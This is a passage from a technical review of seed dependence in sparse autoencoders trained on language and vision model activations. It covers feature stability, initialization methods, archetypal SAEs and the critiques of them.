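| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
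| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

(HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of $k$ at once.)

Song and colleagues found the opposite. In their runs, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs agreed more across seeds than the five other types, including ReLU and JumpReLU. Their 2025 preprint wrongly attributes the 30% overlap on Llama to standard ReLU SAEs instead of TopK SAEs. The published version no longer makes this error.

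The two studies disagree mostly about ReLU SAEs, which were almost perfectly stable in one and had mediocre stability in the other. This difference needs explaining. For TopK SAEs, Song and colleagues' average similarity of 0.80 is compatible with Gerasimov and colleagues' average recurrence of 75%.

Dictionary width can't be the reason, since both studies used 16,384 features. On GPT-2, the ReLU SAE with 91 active features is more stable than the TopK SAE with 32, even though they explain nearly the same variance (0.856 and 0.862). 76% of the ReLU SAE's features are stable, compared with 62% for the TopK SAE. So the ReLU SAEs' stability isn't explained by their poorer reconstruction at the same sparsity, although a dictionary that captures only the easy part of the activations might be easier to reproduce. JumpReLU also has a third as many unstable features as TopK at an identical explained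 variance of 0.902.

The L1 penalty plausibly explains the stability. When several dictionaries reconstruct the data equally well, the penalty can favor one of them, as in the earlier four-unit example. Without the penalty, the starting weights would determine which one training finds.

Dead and very rare features are the best candidate explanation for why Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs did worse. Song and colleagues report that these SAEs had a heavy tail of rarely active features with little similarity between runs, while their TopK SAEs had few dead features. A small share of dead features can reverse a ranking. If live features averaged 0.90 and dead ones were near chance, 13% dead features would lower the overall average to 0.80. Gerasimov and colleagues trained with an auxiliary loss that revives dead features. Their ReLU SAEs can't have had many dead features, because a dead feature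 would count as unstable and only 0.3% of features did.

Poor tuning alone is a less convincing explanation, because Song and colleagues chose the ReLU configuration that gave the highest agreement in their search. But they compared each type at its own best setting, so the types may also differ in sparsity and reconstruction, and there may be better settings that they didn't search. Their SAEs also trained on half as many tokens as the GPT-2 SAEs.

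The choice of language model is another confound. Both comparisons that favour ReLU used GPT-2, and the one that favours TopK used Pythia-160M. Ghosh and colleagues' figures on Gemma-2-2B point toward ReLU, but their experiment did not test seeds.

In Song and colleagues' synthetic test with 16 true features, the TopK SAE came much closer to the true dictionary than the ReLU SAE, but this is weak evidence that TopK selection made the difference. The true coefficients were Gaussian, so half of them were negative, and a ReLU unit can't output a negative number. Sixteen ReLU units therefore cannot represent sixteen features that take both signs. The preprint's proof defines a TopK encoder that keeps the responses with the largest absolute values and preserves their signs. If the experiment used that encoder, the TopK SAE had an advantage unrelated to TopK selection. The usual TopK SAEs on language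 models do not share this advantage because their activations are nonnegative.

On present evidence, ReLU SAEs with few dead features are probably the more reproducible type, though with somewhat worse reconstruction. A direct test would be to train both types from several seeds on the same layer of Pythia-160M, at equal sparsity, and score live and dead features separately.

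## Which features recur, and what the others are

In the main GPT-2 experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, about half of an SAE's features were stable (found in at least 95% of the other runs) and about a tenth were unstable (found in at most 5%). The two groups differ in what activates them, how much harm removing them does, and where their atoms lie. The difference in where the atoms lie suggests that some features may not recur because different runs learn different atoms for the same part of activation space.

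### What activates stable and unstable features

Stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, but frequency is a poor guide to which features recur. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequent features of a Pythia-160M SAE appeared in all eight other runs and the rarest appeared in none. Between these extremes, many features with no counterpart in any other run fired more often than features that all the runs shared.

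In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish stable from unstable features by frequency alone. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen stable feature ranks above a randomly chosen unstable one, so guessing gives 0.5. Frequency gave an AUROC of 0.61 on Pythia-70M and 0.49 on GPT-2. The GPT-2 result is compatible with the averages above because a few very frequent features can raise an average without changing most of the ranking. Lim and colleagues also excluded features that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.3 million tokens.

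*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect common features to recur. It assumes that activations are sparse sums of fixed true features and that the SAE has too few units for all of them. It proves that, with suitable data and the right sparsity, a dictionary close to the best possible loss contains approximately the most prevalent true features, and that a larger dictionary also includes less prevalent ones. Runs would then agree on common features and could differ on those near the cutoff. In the paper's SAEs on text-embedding models, about 70% of the features found at a width of 4,096 had matches in all five larger SAEs, which had widths of up to 131,072. This is consistent with larger dictionaries keeping the common features and adding rarer ones, but it compares SAEs of different widths, not runs that differ only in seed.

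The two groups differ more clearly in the kinds of text that activate them. Unstable features mostly respond to punctuation, formatting and fragments of words. Stable ones respond to whole words, groups of synonyms and broader concepts. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model write an explanation of each feature and then use it to predict which passages activate the feature. Perfect scores were 4.5 times as common among stable features. (A good explanation does not guarantee recurrence, since some features that only one run finds also have accurate explanations, as do features of SAEs trained on a network with random weights.)

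| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of tokens that activate the feature | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Explanations that contain "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |
| Explanations that contain "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |

The word counts cover only features whose explanations scored above 0.7. After seeing 100 examples with anonymous labels, GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 new features from their explanations alone.

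Features for word fragments may be unstable because an SAE with too few units to give every word beginning its own feature has to group them, and many groupings may work about equally well. Which beginnings end up together could then depend on the seed. According to the explanations, one unstable feature responds to words that start with "Rum", "mist" or "of", and another to words that start with "wa", "por" or "po".

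### How much the unstable features matter

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how important each group was by setting randomly chosen features to zero. They measured how much variance the SAE still explained, then put the damaged reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured the model's loss in predicting the next token. To compensate for the lower frequency of unstable features, they removed four of them for every stable one. Over ten random draws, removing the unstable features still did much less harm on both measures.

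Removing four unstable features for every stable one more than compensates for the difference in frequency. Four unstable features fire on 0.72% of tokens in total, compared with 0.44% for one stable feature, so the test removes about 1.6 times as many activations from the unstable group. But the test doesn't equalize activation strength. Stable features reach high values more often, and the squared error grows with the square of the activation. For example, removing ten activations of 1 on different tokens from a perfect reconstruction adds 10 to the squared error, while removing a single activation of 10 adds 100, even though the total activation removed is the same.

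Unstable features activate more weakly, which counts toward whether they matter less overall. Lim and colleagues found a similar difference on Pythia-70M by removing one feature at a time. The average rise in error per firing separated stable from unstable features with an AUROC of 0.80. But the masking test can't show that GPT-2 relies less on an unstable feature than on an equally strong stable one. That would require pairs of features matched for both frequency and strength.

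About 1,600 of the 16,384 features are unstable. Each is active on about 0.18% of tokens, so together they supply only about 3 of the 64 active features on a typical token, and removing them all would leave most of the code intact. Stable features supply about 38 of the 64.

### One plane, two sets of directions

When a feature is missing from another run, that run's dictionary may not capture the part of the activations that the feature describes, or it may capture that part with different atoms.

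Suppose part of the activations lies in a plane. Run A covers the plane with three atoms at 0°, 120° and 240°, and run B with three atoms at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can reproduce every point in the plane with nonnegative coefficients and at most two active atoms. For example, the point (1, 0) is run A's first atom and also the sum of run B's atoms at 60° and 300°, (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87). If the data spread evenly in all directions, neither set has an advantage. The nearest atoms of the two runs are 60° apart, so their cosine similarity is 0.5. At a threshold of 0.7, no feature recurs, even though both runs span the same plane.

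The uniqueness theorems do not rule out this case. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark condition in the theorem that Song and colleagues use fails when a code can have two or more active atoms.

To look for such a shared subspace in GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues measured how many dimensions the atoms of each group occupy. They used the effective rank,

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big),$$

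where $p_i$ is the $i$-th singular value of the matrix of atoms divided by the sum of all its singular values. Atoms that use ten dimensions equally have an effective rank of 10, and the number drops if they use some of those dimensions less. In samples of equal size, stable atoms had an effective rank of about 620 out of 768. Unstable atoms had about 500, and those that reappeared in at most 1% of runs had about 450.

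So the unstable atoms occupy fewer dimensions, but 450 dimensions still leave far more room for different choices of atoms than a plane does. If two runs each placed 1,600 random atoms in the same 450 dimensions, an atom's best match would have a cosine similarity of about 0.16. Two subspaces of this size also overlap heavily by chance, because a random direction in 768 dimensions has on average 59% of its squared length in any given 450-dimensional subspace.

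Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions of one run's unstable atoms capture those of another run well. The overlap expected by chance is also large, however, so their classifier provides stronger evidence. They trained it to recognize unstable features from the atoms of one run and applied it to another run. Its F1 score, which reaches 1 only if it finds every unstable feature without false alarms, was about 0.7 on both runs, compared with about 0.2 for labelling every feature unstable. Unstable atoms therefore lie in a characteristic part of activation space that is largely the same across runs.

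### The synthetic test

To test whether sharing a subspace is enough to make features unstable, Gerasimov and colleagues built the synthetic data described earlier, with 80 ordinary true features and 20 in a single plane. Features from the plane reappeared in only about 25% of the other runs, but the atoms that different runs learned for them spanned more similar subspaces than expected by chance. The same pattern appeared for other subspace dimensions and values of $k$.

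This reproduces the pattern in GPT-2, but rotation within the plane can't be the whole explanation. If a run placed four evenly spaced atoms in the plane, every direction there would lie within 45° of one of them, a cosine similarity of at least 0.71, which passes the threshold. With twenty randomly placed atoms, a given direction would lack a match only 0.3% of the time. A reappearance rate of 25% therefore suggests that most learned atoms point partly out of the plane and mix its features with others, or that each run has very few atoms in the plane.

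The data also contained information that could have helped tell apart the twenty features the SAEs disagreed about, but the SAEs did not use it. About a third of the inputs contain exactly one of these features. Gerasimov and colleagues took inputs on which a single unstable feature was active and added the SAE's reconstruction error to that feature's contribution. If the SAE has the ordinary features right, the sum is the true feature from the plane. Clustering these vectors produced atoms considerably closer to the true features than the SAE's own, though recovery was partial. The procedure requires knowing the number of features in the plane, and retraining the encoder around the corrected atoms did not improve reconstruction.

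Gerasimov and colleagues consider the mechanism sufficient to produce unstable features, but they state that their results do not prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

### One direction, rebuilt differently by every run

In some language models, a single direction causes the same kind of ambiguity. On certain tokens, a few coordinates take enormous values, called massive activations, and one direction can then account for most of the variance (97% in a middle layer of GPT-2). In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained TopK SAEs with seeds that set both the initial weights and the batch order. They ranked features by how much the language model's loss rises when each is set to zero. Of the 50 most important features on GPT-2, 5.5% recurred in another run, compared with 46.6% of the whole dictionary.

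Their proof shows how this can happen. Let $v$ be the dominant direction and $u$ any direction perpendicular to it, both of length one, and take the two atoms

$$d_+ = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u .$$

When both atoms are equally active, their parts along $u$ cancel and only $v$ remains. Another run can use a different perpendicular direction $u'$ and reconstruct $v$ just as exactly. If $u'$ is perpendicular to $u$ and $\theta$ is 60°, the atoms of the two runs have a cosine similarity of only $\cos^2 60° = 0.25$. When a TopK SAE has spare active slots, its objective does not favor a single atom along $v$. An L1 penalty does, because the single atom needs the smallest total activation, and ReLU SAEs with such a penalty did not show the reversal.

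The cancellation also makes these features look more important than they are. With $\theta$ at 75° and an input equal to $v$, removing both atoms leaves a squared error of 1, but removing only one leaves 3.7, because nothing cancels the part of the other atom perpendicular to $v$. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature perpendicular to the dominant direction. This reproduced 88–100% of the average rise in loss from removing the whole feature.

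Removing the dominant direction from the activations before training raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred on GPT-2 to 73%. Across the affected models, the share rose from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%. For the whole GPT-2 dictionary, it hardly changed, going from 47% to 44%. The features that jointly reconstruct the dominant direction make up only about 1% of a dictionary, so they can't account for most of the disagreement between runs.

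The top-50 result seems to contradict the masking test, in which unstable features mattered less. Differences in the activations probably explain this. An SAE that reproduced only the dominant direction would explain 97% of the variance in Delisle and Tan's data. Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs explained 89%, so this direction must have accounted for much less of the variance in their data.

Delisle and Tan also provide some evidence on whether the subspaces themselves recur. They compared the spans of features that lean toward the dominant direction, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1. The score was 0.68 on GPT-2 (0.59 expected by chance) and 0.27 on Pythia-6.9B (0.03 expected by chance). The spans agreed more than expected by chance in all nine models compared, but far from perfectly.

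*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun and Stolfo, 2025) studied features that fire on a large share of tokens. These features often come in opposite pairs that reconstruct a particular direction. Removing their subspace from the activations and retraining an SAE suppressed new features of this kind, which is good evidence that the subspace comes from the model and not from the SAE's starting weights.

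### Concepts that form curves

Some concepts vary continuously or in a cycle, and a network may represent them along a curve. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the activations for the days of the week form a loop. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue that an SAE can represent such a concept in two ways. A few atoms can span the subspace that contains the curve, and then the same atoms are active for every value of the concept. Alternatively, atoms can tile the curve, with each one active on its own stretch. The spanning atoms can rotate within the subspace and the tiles can shift along the curve, so different starting weights may lead to different but equally valid features.

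The SAEs trained on Llama fell between these two cases. They used many overlapping features for one concept, more than the dimension of its subspace requires. Among the features for calendar years, some fired on every tenth year, matching the last digit, while others carried information about the decade.

Tiling can also lower the training loss. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that ReLU SAEs trained on points on a circle reached a slightly lower loss when they used more features, each active on a smaller part of the circle. A circle has no natural starting point, so a tiling and a rotated copy of it fit evenly spread data equally well.

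However, cosine similarity may not detect this kind of difference. Suppose one run learns twelve atoms spaced 30° apart around a circle, and another learns the same set shifted by 15°. Each atom has a match with a cosine similarity of 0.97, so every feature counts as recurring, even though the matched features respond to different parts of the circle. Curved concepts could therefore make runs differ more than the usual percentages of recurring features show. They would produce unmatched atoms only if the atoms were spaced very far apart or the curve ran through more dimensions.

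The directions of atoms also don't show which atoms belong to the same concept. Bhalla and colleagues recovered the groups for colors, days and temperature better by using which features fire together, or avoid firing together, than by using decoder similarity. Comparing such groups across seeds would test their explanation more directly than comparing single atoms.

### Crowded features recur more often

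Lim and colleagues found that features in crowded regions recur more often. They had expected these features to recur less often, because runs might choose freely among the atoms in a shared region.

They trained three TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia-70M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the initial weights. A feature counted as stable if both other runs contained a match and as unstable if neither did. They left out the rest. A simple classifier then predicted stability from six statistics of a single run:

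- how often the feature fires;
- its average activation when it fires;
- how much the reconstruction error rises, per firing, without it;
- the length of its encoder vector;
- its encoder bias;
- its crowding, the average cosine similarity between its atom and the ten nearest atoms in the same dictionary.

A classifier using these statistics together scored an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for frequency alone. Crowding was the best single statistic, at 0.816. The same classifier scored about 0.85 on Pythia-160M without retraining. It scored 0.77 on GPT-2, but only after the statistics were rescaled to GPT-2's range.

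Crowding and stability are both calculated from similarities between atoms, which might be enough to link them. As a first control, Lim and colleagues randomly rotated the other run's dictionary, which preserves its internal geometry but destroys any correspondence with the first dictionary. No atom then had a match above 0.7, so they labelled the best-matching atoms stable, keeping the share of stable atoms the same as before. Crowding predicted these labels no better than chance (AUROC 0.501).

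The rotation also moves the second dictionary's crowded regions away from those of the first, so it can't rule out matches caused by crowding. If both runs crowd their atoms into the same region, an atom there may pass the threshold only because it has many candidates nearby. The second control tests for this by comparing activations. Stable features and their best matches had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03. Agreement was higher in the most crowded tenth of features (0.95) than in the most isolated tenth (0.87), so the crowded features that recur respond to the same tokens in both runs.

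Lim and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove that the matched features play the same causal role. In Li's ablation test on vision models, between 12% and 70% of matched pairs had nearly the same effect on the output, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size.

The crowding result seems to conflict with the simplest version of the subspace account. In the synthetic test, the features that failed to recur were the crowded ones. But that crowding was among the true features, whereas Lim and colleagues measured crowding among learned atoms. An SAE that can't separate crowded true features may instead learn a few scattered mixtures of them, which would count as isolated. Measuring crowding in the synthetic SAEs would show whether this happens.

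Atoms in a large space can also share a smaller subspace without being crowded. Confining 1,600 random atoms to 450 dimensions instead of 768 raises the similarity between nearest neighbours only from about 0.12 to 0.16. The activation control covers only matched features, but the subspace account is about unmatched ones.

Isolation may also be a sign of unfinished training. Atoms start in random directions, which are isolated in a space this large, and training moves them toward structure in the data. An isolated atom may have moved very little. The six statistics predicted stability even better after 50 million tokens, with an AUROC of 0.937, when only 15% of the labelled features were stable, compared with 76% after a billion tokens. If this reading is right, some unstable features are still close to their random starting directions, and no shared subspace is needed to explain them. Tracking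 how far each atom has moved from its start would help distinguish the two explanations.

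## What happens when the initialization is changed on purpose

If some atoms end training close to where they began, a different initialization method should change the finished dictionary. Several methods are in use, but researchers mostly chose them to speed up training or prevent dead features. Their experiments therefore tend to report the loss or the number of dead features, and only a few compare the learned features.

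### Starts chosen for speed and live features

The usual method initializes the atoms as random unit vectors. Gao and colleagues also start with the encoder tied to the decoder, though the two can diverge during training.

A short calculation suggests why the tied start keeps features alive. Let the reconstruction be zero at first, and let a single feature with atom $d$ respond to the input $x$ with activation $a$. Adding $a\,d$ to the reconstruction changes the squared error by

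$$\|x - a\,d\|^2 - \|x\|^2 = a^2 - 2a\langle d, x\rangle .$$

If the encoder row is $d$ itself, then $a = \langle d, x\rangle$ and the change is $-a^2$, so the feature reduces the error from the start. If the encoder row is an unrelated random direction, $\langle d, x\rangle$ averages about zero and the change is about $+a^2$. The gradient then first pushes the activation down, which can leave the feature dead.

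Gao and colleagues tested how changing the initialization affects loss and dead features in SAEs trained on GPT-2. In an SAE with about 2 million features, the number of dead features spiked early and then generally fell if the encoder was initially tied to the decoder, if the auxiliary loss was on, or both. In a smaller SAE, the tied start also improved reconstruction substantially. Scaling the encoder so that the first reconstructions had the same length as the inputs made no difference with a tied start and was slightly harmful without one.

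The decoder bias also usually starts at the geometric median of a sample of activations (the point with the smallest total distance to them). The encoder subtracts this bias from every input, which should remove most of the constant offset that, in the analysis by Simon and colleagues, can make features dead before the first training step. Because the median comes from the data, it hardly varies with the seed.

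Gao and colleagues come closest to comparing features when they manually inspect the ones that fire most often in several GPT-2 SAEs trained in different ways. The top two were always the same. One fires increasingly toward the end of the context, and the other toward the beginning. But features this frequent are a special case, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of initialization.

Atoms can also start at data points or at k-means centroids. An atom that starts near some inputs is likely to respond to them and so receive a gradient from the first step. *SplInterp* (2025) starts 80 atoms near the data in a toy problem with 100 points in the plane, as part of an argument that SAEs bridge k-means and principal component analysis.

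### Resampling is a second initialization

Resetting a dead feature reinitializes it partway through training. Bricken and colleagues point the reset feature toward a badly reconstructed input, so its new direction depends on what the rest of the dictionary has already learned. If two runs have already learned different dictionaries, their reconstruction errors differ, and so their reset features can differ too. Gao and colleagues avoid the abrupt reset by using an auxiliary loss that moves dead features gradually from their current positions.

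Tang and colleagues tested resampling on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with an SAE of 131,072 features at layer 12. They trained for 30,000 steps of 4,096 activations each, about 123 million in all. Resetting dead features after 5,000 steps led to a lower final loss than ordinary training. They interpret this as an escape from a spurious minimum, which fits the earlier example of start A, where a dead unit could not recover through the ordinary gradient. The result also fits the simpler account that an SAE with more live features reconstructs better.

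The experiment did not compare features, so it does not show whether resets make separate runs more alike. The little evidence available comes from Liu's experiment, in which resampling raised agreement only temporarily.

### Archetypal SAEs

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tried to make dictionaries reproducible by tying the atoms to the data. They worked with vision models. Their method first groups the activations with k-means and stores the centroids, 32,000 in their experiments, as the rows of a matrix $C$. With one atom per row, the dictionary is

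$$D = WC + \Lambda .$$

The entries of $W$ are nonnegative and each row sums to one, so $WC$ makes every atom a weighted average of the centroids, which lies in their convex hull. The correction $\Lambda$ can then move each atom by a distance of at most $\delta$. Training adjusts $W$ and $\Lambda$ but keeps $C$ fixed.

On DINOv2, with 2,000 atoms, the average matched cosine similarity between runs was 0.927 for the relaxed archetypal SAE, compared with 0.542 for the TopK SAE and 0.710 for a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty. The archetypal SAE explained 89.3% of the variance and the TopK SAE 89.5%, so the added stability seemed to reduce explained variance very little.

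Fel and colleagues attribute the stability to the geometry. A free atom can drift anywhere, they argue, while an archetypal atom has to stay near the data. They support this with a bound on the distance between two archetypal dictionaries. For two runs with $m$ atoms on the same data matrix $A$, it reduces to

$$\|D - D'\|_F \le 2\sqrt{m}\,\|A\|_F ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This bound doesn't help. An average of data points is never longer than the longest data point, so two such dictionaries can't be further apart than $2\sqrt m$ times that length, whatever training does. For 32,000 data points of equal length, the theorem's bound is 179 times as large as this trivial one.

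The hull also restricts the atoms much less than it seems to. For example, three equally common centroids at (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) have an average of zero. The point (0, 3) lies outside their triangle, but (0, 0.5) lies inside, with weights of about 0.33, 0.58 and 0.08. Both points lie in the same direction from the origin, and cosine similarity ignores length. An atom at (0, 0.5) can replace one at (0, 3) if its activation is six times as large.

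The same holds in general for centred activations. Their mean, which is the average of the centroids weighted by cluster size, is zero, so if the centroids span the space, their hull surrounds the origin and contains a short vector in every direction. The constraint may still affect how training proceeds, but it doesn't rule out any direction, so it can't by itself force two runs to agree.

### Identical decoders before the first step

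Brzozowski and Chung traced the stability to the initialization. In the published code, $W$ starts as the identity matrix and $\Lambda$ as zero, so each atom starts as the centroid with the same index. All runs share one set of centroids, so their decoders are identical before training, and the seed changes only the encoder's weights and the order of the batches. The TopK SAEs in the comparison lacked this advantage because each started with its own random decoder.

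To separate the effect of the constraint from that of the initialization, Brzozowski and Chung ran two ablations. The first kept the archetypal SAE's initialization but froze $W$ and lifted the limit on $\Lambda$, so the atoms started at the centroids and could then move freely. The second initialized the decoder of an ordinary TopK SAE at the same centroids. They used DINOv2 activations for images of rabbits, from the public example by Fel and colleagues, and activations from layer 6 of Pythia-160M. They centred both sets of activations because a large mean inflates cosine similarity. The distances in the table are one minus the average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching.

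| SAE and start | DINOv2: distance between runs | DINOv2: explained variance | Pythia-160M: distance between runs | Pythia-160M: explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, separate random starts | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared centroids | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Archetypal without the constraint, shared centroids | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |
| TopK, shared centroids | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

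The last two rows agree exactly because, as Brzozowski and Chung point out, the two ablations are the same model written in two ways. Together they count as one piece of evidence, but it is strong evidence that the constraint did not produce the stability. Removing the constraint lowered the distance. If the constraint had been responsible, removing it should have raised the distance toward the random-start values of 0.433 and 0.200. On Pythia, the full archetypal SAE's runs began in perfect agreement but ended only slightly more stable than TopK SAEs from separate starts, and its reconstruction was much worse.

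Brzozowski and Chung suggest that centroids are a good place to start because they lie in dense regions, which leaves the atoms less distance to travel. The table does not establish this, because it lacks a pair of TopK SAEs that share a random decoder. If those also ended about 0.07 apart on DINOv2, the shared start would explain the result, rather than the centroids. On Pythia, the centroid start led to slightly lower explained variance than random starts did. It would also be useful to match a run that began at centroids with one that began at random. Their agreement would directly measure how much the finished dictionary depends on the kind of start.

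### Stability and stabilization

Brzozowski and Chung use the case to distinguish two ideas that papers on SAEs often conflate. Stability means that dictionaries agree at the end of training, whatever the cause, while stabilization means that runs that started with different dictionaries move toward the same one. Only stabilization is evidence that the data lead different runs to the same dictionary.

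Stability alone is easy to get, since two SAEs that share a random decoder and never update it are perfectly stable. Even atoms that move can remain similar across SAEs because of a shared start. Suppose two of Korznikov and colleagues' constrained SAEs started from the same random decoder, and each atom moved as far as allowed, to a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point. If the two SAEs' atoms moved in unrelated directions, matched atoms would still have a similarity of about 0.64.

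The remedy is to start the runs apart and track the distance between them during training. Brzozowski and Chung did this on Pythia-160M, training dictionaries of 4,096 atoms, 20 of them active, for 50 million tokens. They measured the average cosine distance from each atom to its nearest neighbour in the other run, so their distances are not comparable with the numbers in the table.

When $W$ and $\Lambda$ were drawn at random, two archetypal runs started 0.88 apart, about as far as unrelated directions would be, and ended 0.35 apart. Ordinary TopK runs from separate random starts ended 0.17 apart. Brzozowski and Chung say the archetypal runs converged at roughly half the rate of the TopK runs, which slightly overstates the gap, since the archetypal runs closed about 60% of their initial distance and the TopK runs about 80%. Archetypal SAEs do stabilize, but more slowly than the TopK SAEs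 they were meant to improve on.

Archetypal runs that shared their centroids stayed at a distance of zero from each other throughout. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where SAEs of the same kind on the same layer ended 0.170 apart. The two experiments used different measures, texts and training lengths, but the discrepancy remains unexplained. Brzozowski and Chung argue that the limit on $\Lambda$ keeps such runs within $2\delta$ of each other. Their argument overlooks $W$, which can also change differently in each run.

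The random start may also have handicapped the archetypal dictionary. If each row of $W$ spreads its weight over all 4,096 centred centroids, they nearly cancel, and their weighted sum is only about a sixtieth as long as a typical centroid. The atom's direction then comes mostly from $\Lambda$, and training has to concentrate the weights on a few centroids before the hull can contribute much. A fairer test would compute the centroids separately for each run, with a different k-means seed, and start the atoms at those centroids.

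Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge that they did not vary the hyperparameters, that longer training might change the order of the results, and that they tested only one class of images and one layer of one language model. They also did not repeat the experiments in which Fel and colleagues altered 5% or 10% of the data and saw a similar pattern. Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. The critique's main point is still convincing because, whatever the exact numbers, runs with identical starting decoders cannot show that separate starts lead to the same dictionary.

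Fel and colleagues also report benefits that don't depend on agreement between runs. In one test, they made collages of four objects and checked whether a single feature could indicate the presence of each object. Across four vision models, the relaxed archetypal SAE reached 94–96% accuracy, compared with 81–83% for the TopK SAE. Brzozowski and Chung take no position on such benefits. The same ablation would be worth running on this test, since a TopK SAE that starts at the centroids might do equally well.

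Stabilization can also fail completely. Lim and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M from separate initializations for increasing numbers of tokens. With 64 active features, the share of stable features rose along an S-shaped curve to about 64% at a billion tokens, and with 128 it reached about 56%. With 256, it stayed near zero throughout.

Pythia-70M has only 512 dimensions at each layer, so an input with 256 active features uses half as many atoms as there are dimensions. Gao and colleagues found that at about the same $k$, GPT-2 SAEs begin to learn many features that fire on a large share of inputs, and suggested that a solution resembling principal components becomes competitive. If the same happens in Pythia-70M, many different sets of atoms may fit about equally well, and separate runs would have no common dictionary to converge to.

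### One seed for every layer

A shared initialization can also affect SAEs trained on different activations. Paulo and Belrose think a shared seed likely helped features match between neighbouring layers in the Gemma Scope collection.

If the SAEs for two layers have the same shape and are initialized with the same seed, feature 500 starts from the same atom in both. Neighbouring layers have similar activations in the residual stream, so training probably moves both copies of feature 500 in similar directions. The copies may then match after training, even in cases where they would have diverged if one SAE had used a different seed.

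Dictionaries that line up may make it easier to follow a feature from layer to layer, but the matches overstate the evidence that the network itself carries the same features forward. The size of this effect is unknown, and retraining the SAE for one layer from a new seed would measure it.

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared features across language models, using two sets of SAEs on the same model as a control. They trained ReLU SAEs on every layer of Pythia-160M and of Mamba, a similarly sized model with a different architecture. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activations correlated best with it over a million tokens. These best correlations averaged 0.74. The average was 0.76 between Pythia and a copy trained from another seed, and 0.81 between the two sets of SAEs on the same Pythia model.

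The match between Pythia and Mamba falls 0.26 short of perfect, but even retraining the SAEs on the same model produces a shortfall of 0.19. The difference between the architectures therefore seems to account for little of the mismatch. The comparison slightly favors Mamba, because its 24 layers offer twice as many candidates for each match as Pythia's 12.

### A trained dictionary as the start

In one experiment with classical dictionary learning, the initialization affected only the speed. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, generated inputs in 47 dimensions from 100 true features, with ten active at a time. They learned the dictionary by alternating minimization, finding the codes with FISTA, an iterative solver for sparse coding with an L1 penalty. They started either from the decoder of a trained SAE or from a random dictionary.

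The score was the average correlation between recovered and true activations, on inputs that combined features in ways absent from the training data. Dictionary learning that started from a TopK SAE's decoder scored 0.87 at first and 0.94 after five rounds. From a random dictionary, it scored 0.30 at first and took about 50 rounds to reach 0.94. Starting from the decoders of ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs saved between 20 and 50 rounds. In every case, the SAE and random starts reached the same final score. Two dictionaries that both score 0.94 must also be similar to each other, which equal losses alone would not have shown.

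The result counts against the idea that runs with different random initializations inevitably learn different dictionaries. It also suggests that the TopK SAE had stopped within reach of the correct solution, since another algorithm starting from its decoder got there in a few rounds. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues held the dictionary fixed and solved only for the codes, the initialization made no difference after 100 iterations. This is expected because solving for the codes alone is a convex problem, and it means that any dependence on initialization comes from learning the dictionary.

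This example is easy, however, because in 47 dimensions a random vector has a cosine similarity of roughly 0.4 with the nearest of 100 true features, compared with about 0.15 in the earlier 768-dimensional example. With 5,000 or more true features, neither start led to a good dictionary. Equal scores in that case don't show that the two dictionaries are similar, since both can be far from the truth and also far from each other.

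A shortage of data may explain this failure better than the initialization does. The experiments with larger dictionaries used 5,000 training inputs. With 5,000 true features and ten active in each input, each feature appeared in only about ten inputs. Repeating the comparison with far more inputs would show whether random initialization still catches up when the dictionary is large.

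## Training methods meant to reduce seed dependence

Some methods improve the initialization and leave the training problem unchanged, while others change the problem or combine the results of several runs. Changing the problem can help runs escape inferior solutions, or it can favour one of several dictionaries that would otherwise be tied. Reconstruction error helps distinguish these effects, because escaping an inferior solution should lower the error, whereas choosing among tied dictionaries can at best leave it unchanged.

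### Tying each encoder vector to its atom

In an ordinary SAE, a feature's encoder vector $w_i$ and its atom $d_i$ can come to point in different directions during training. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) computed the inner product $w_i \cdot d_i$ in pretrained SAEs for three language models and found two clusters, one of well-aligned features and one of features with values near 0. In an SAE on Pythia, features with higher inner products also tended to have closer matches in a larger dictionary (correlation 0.65).

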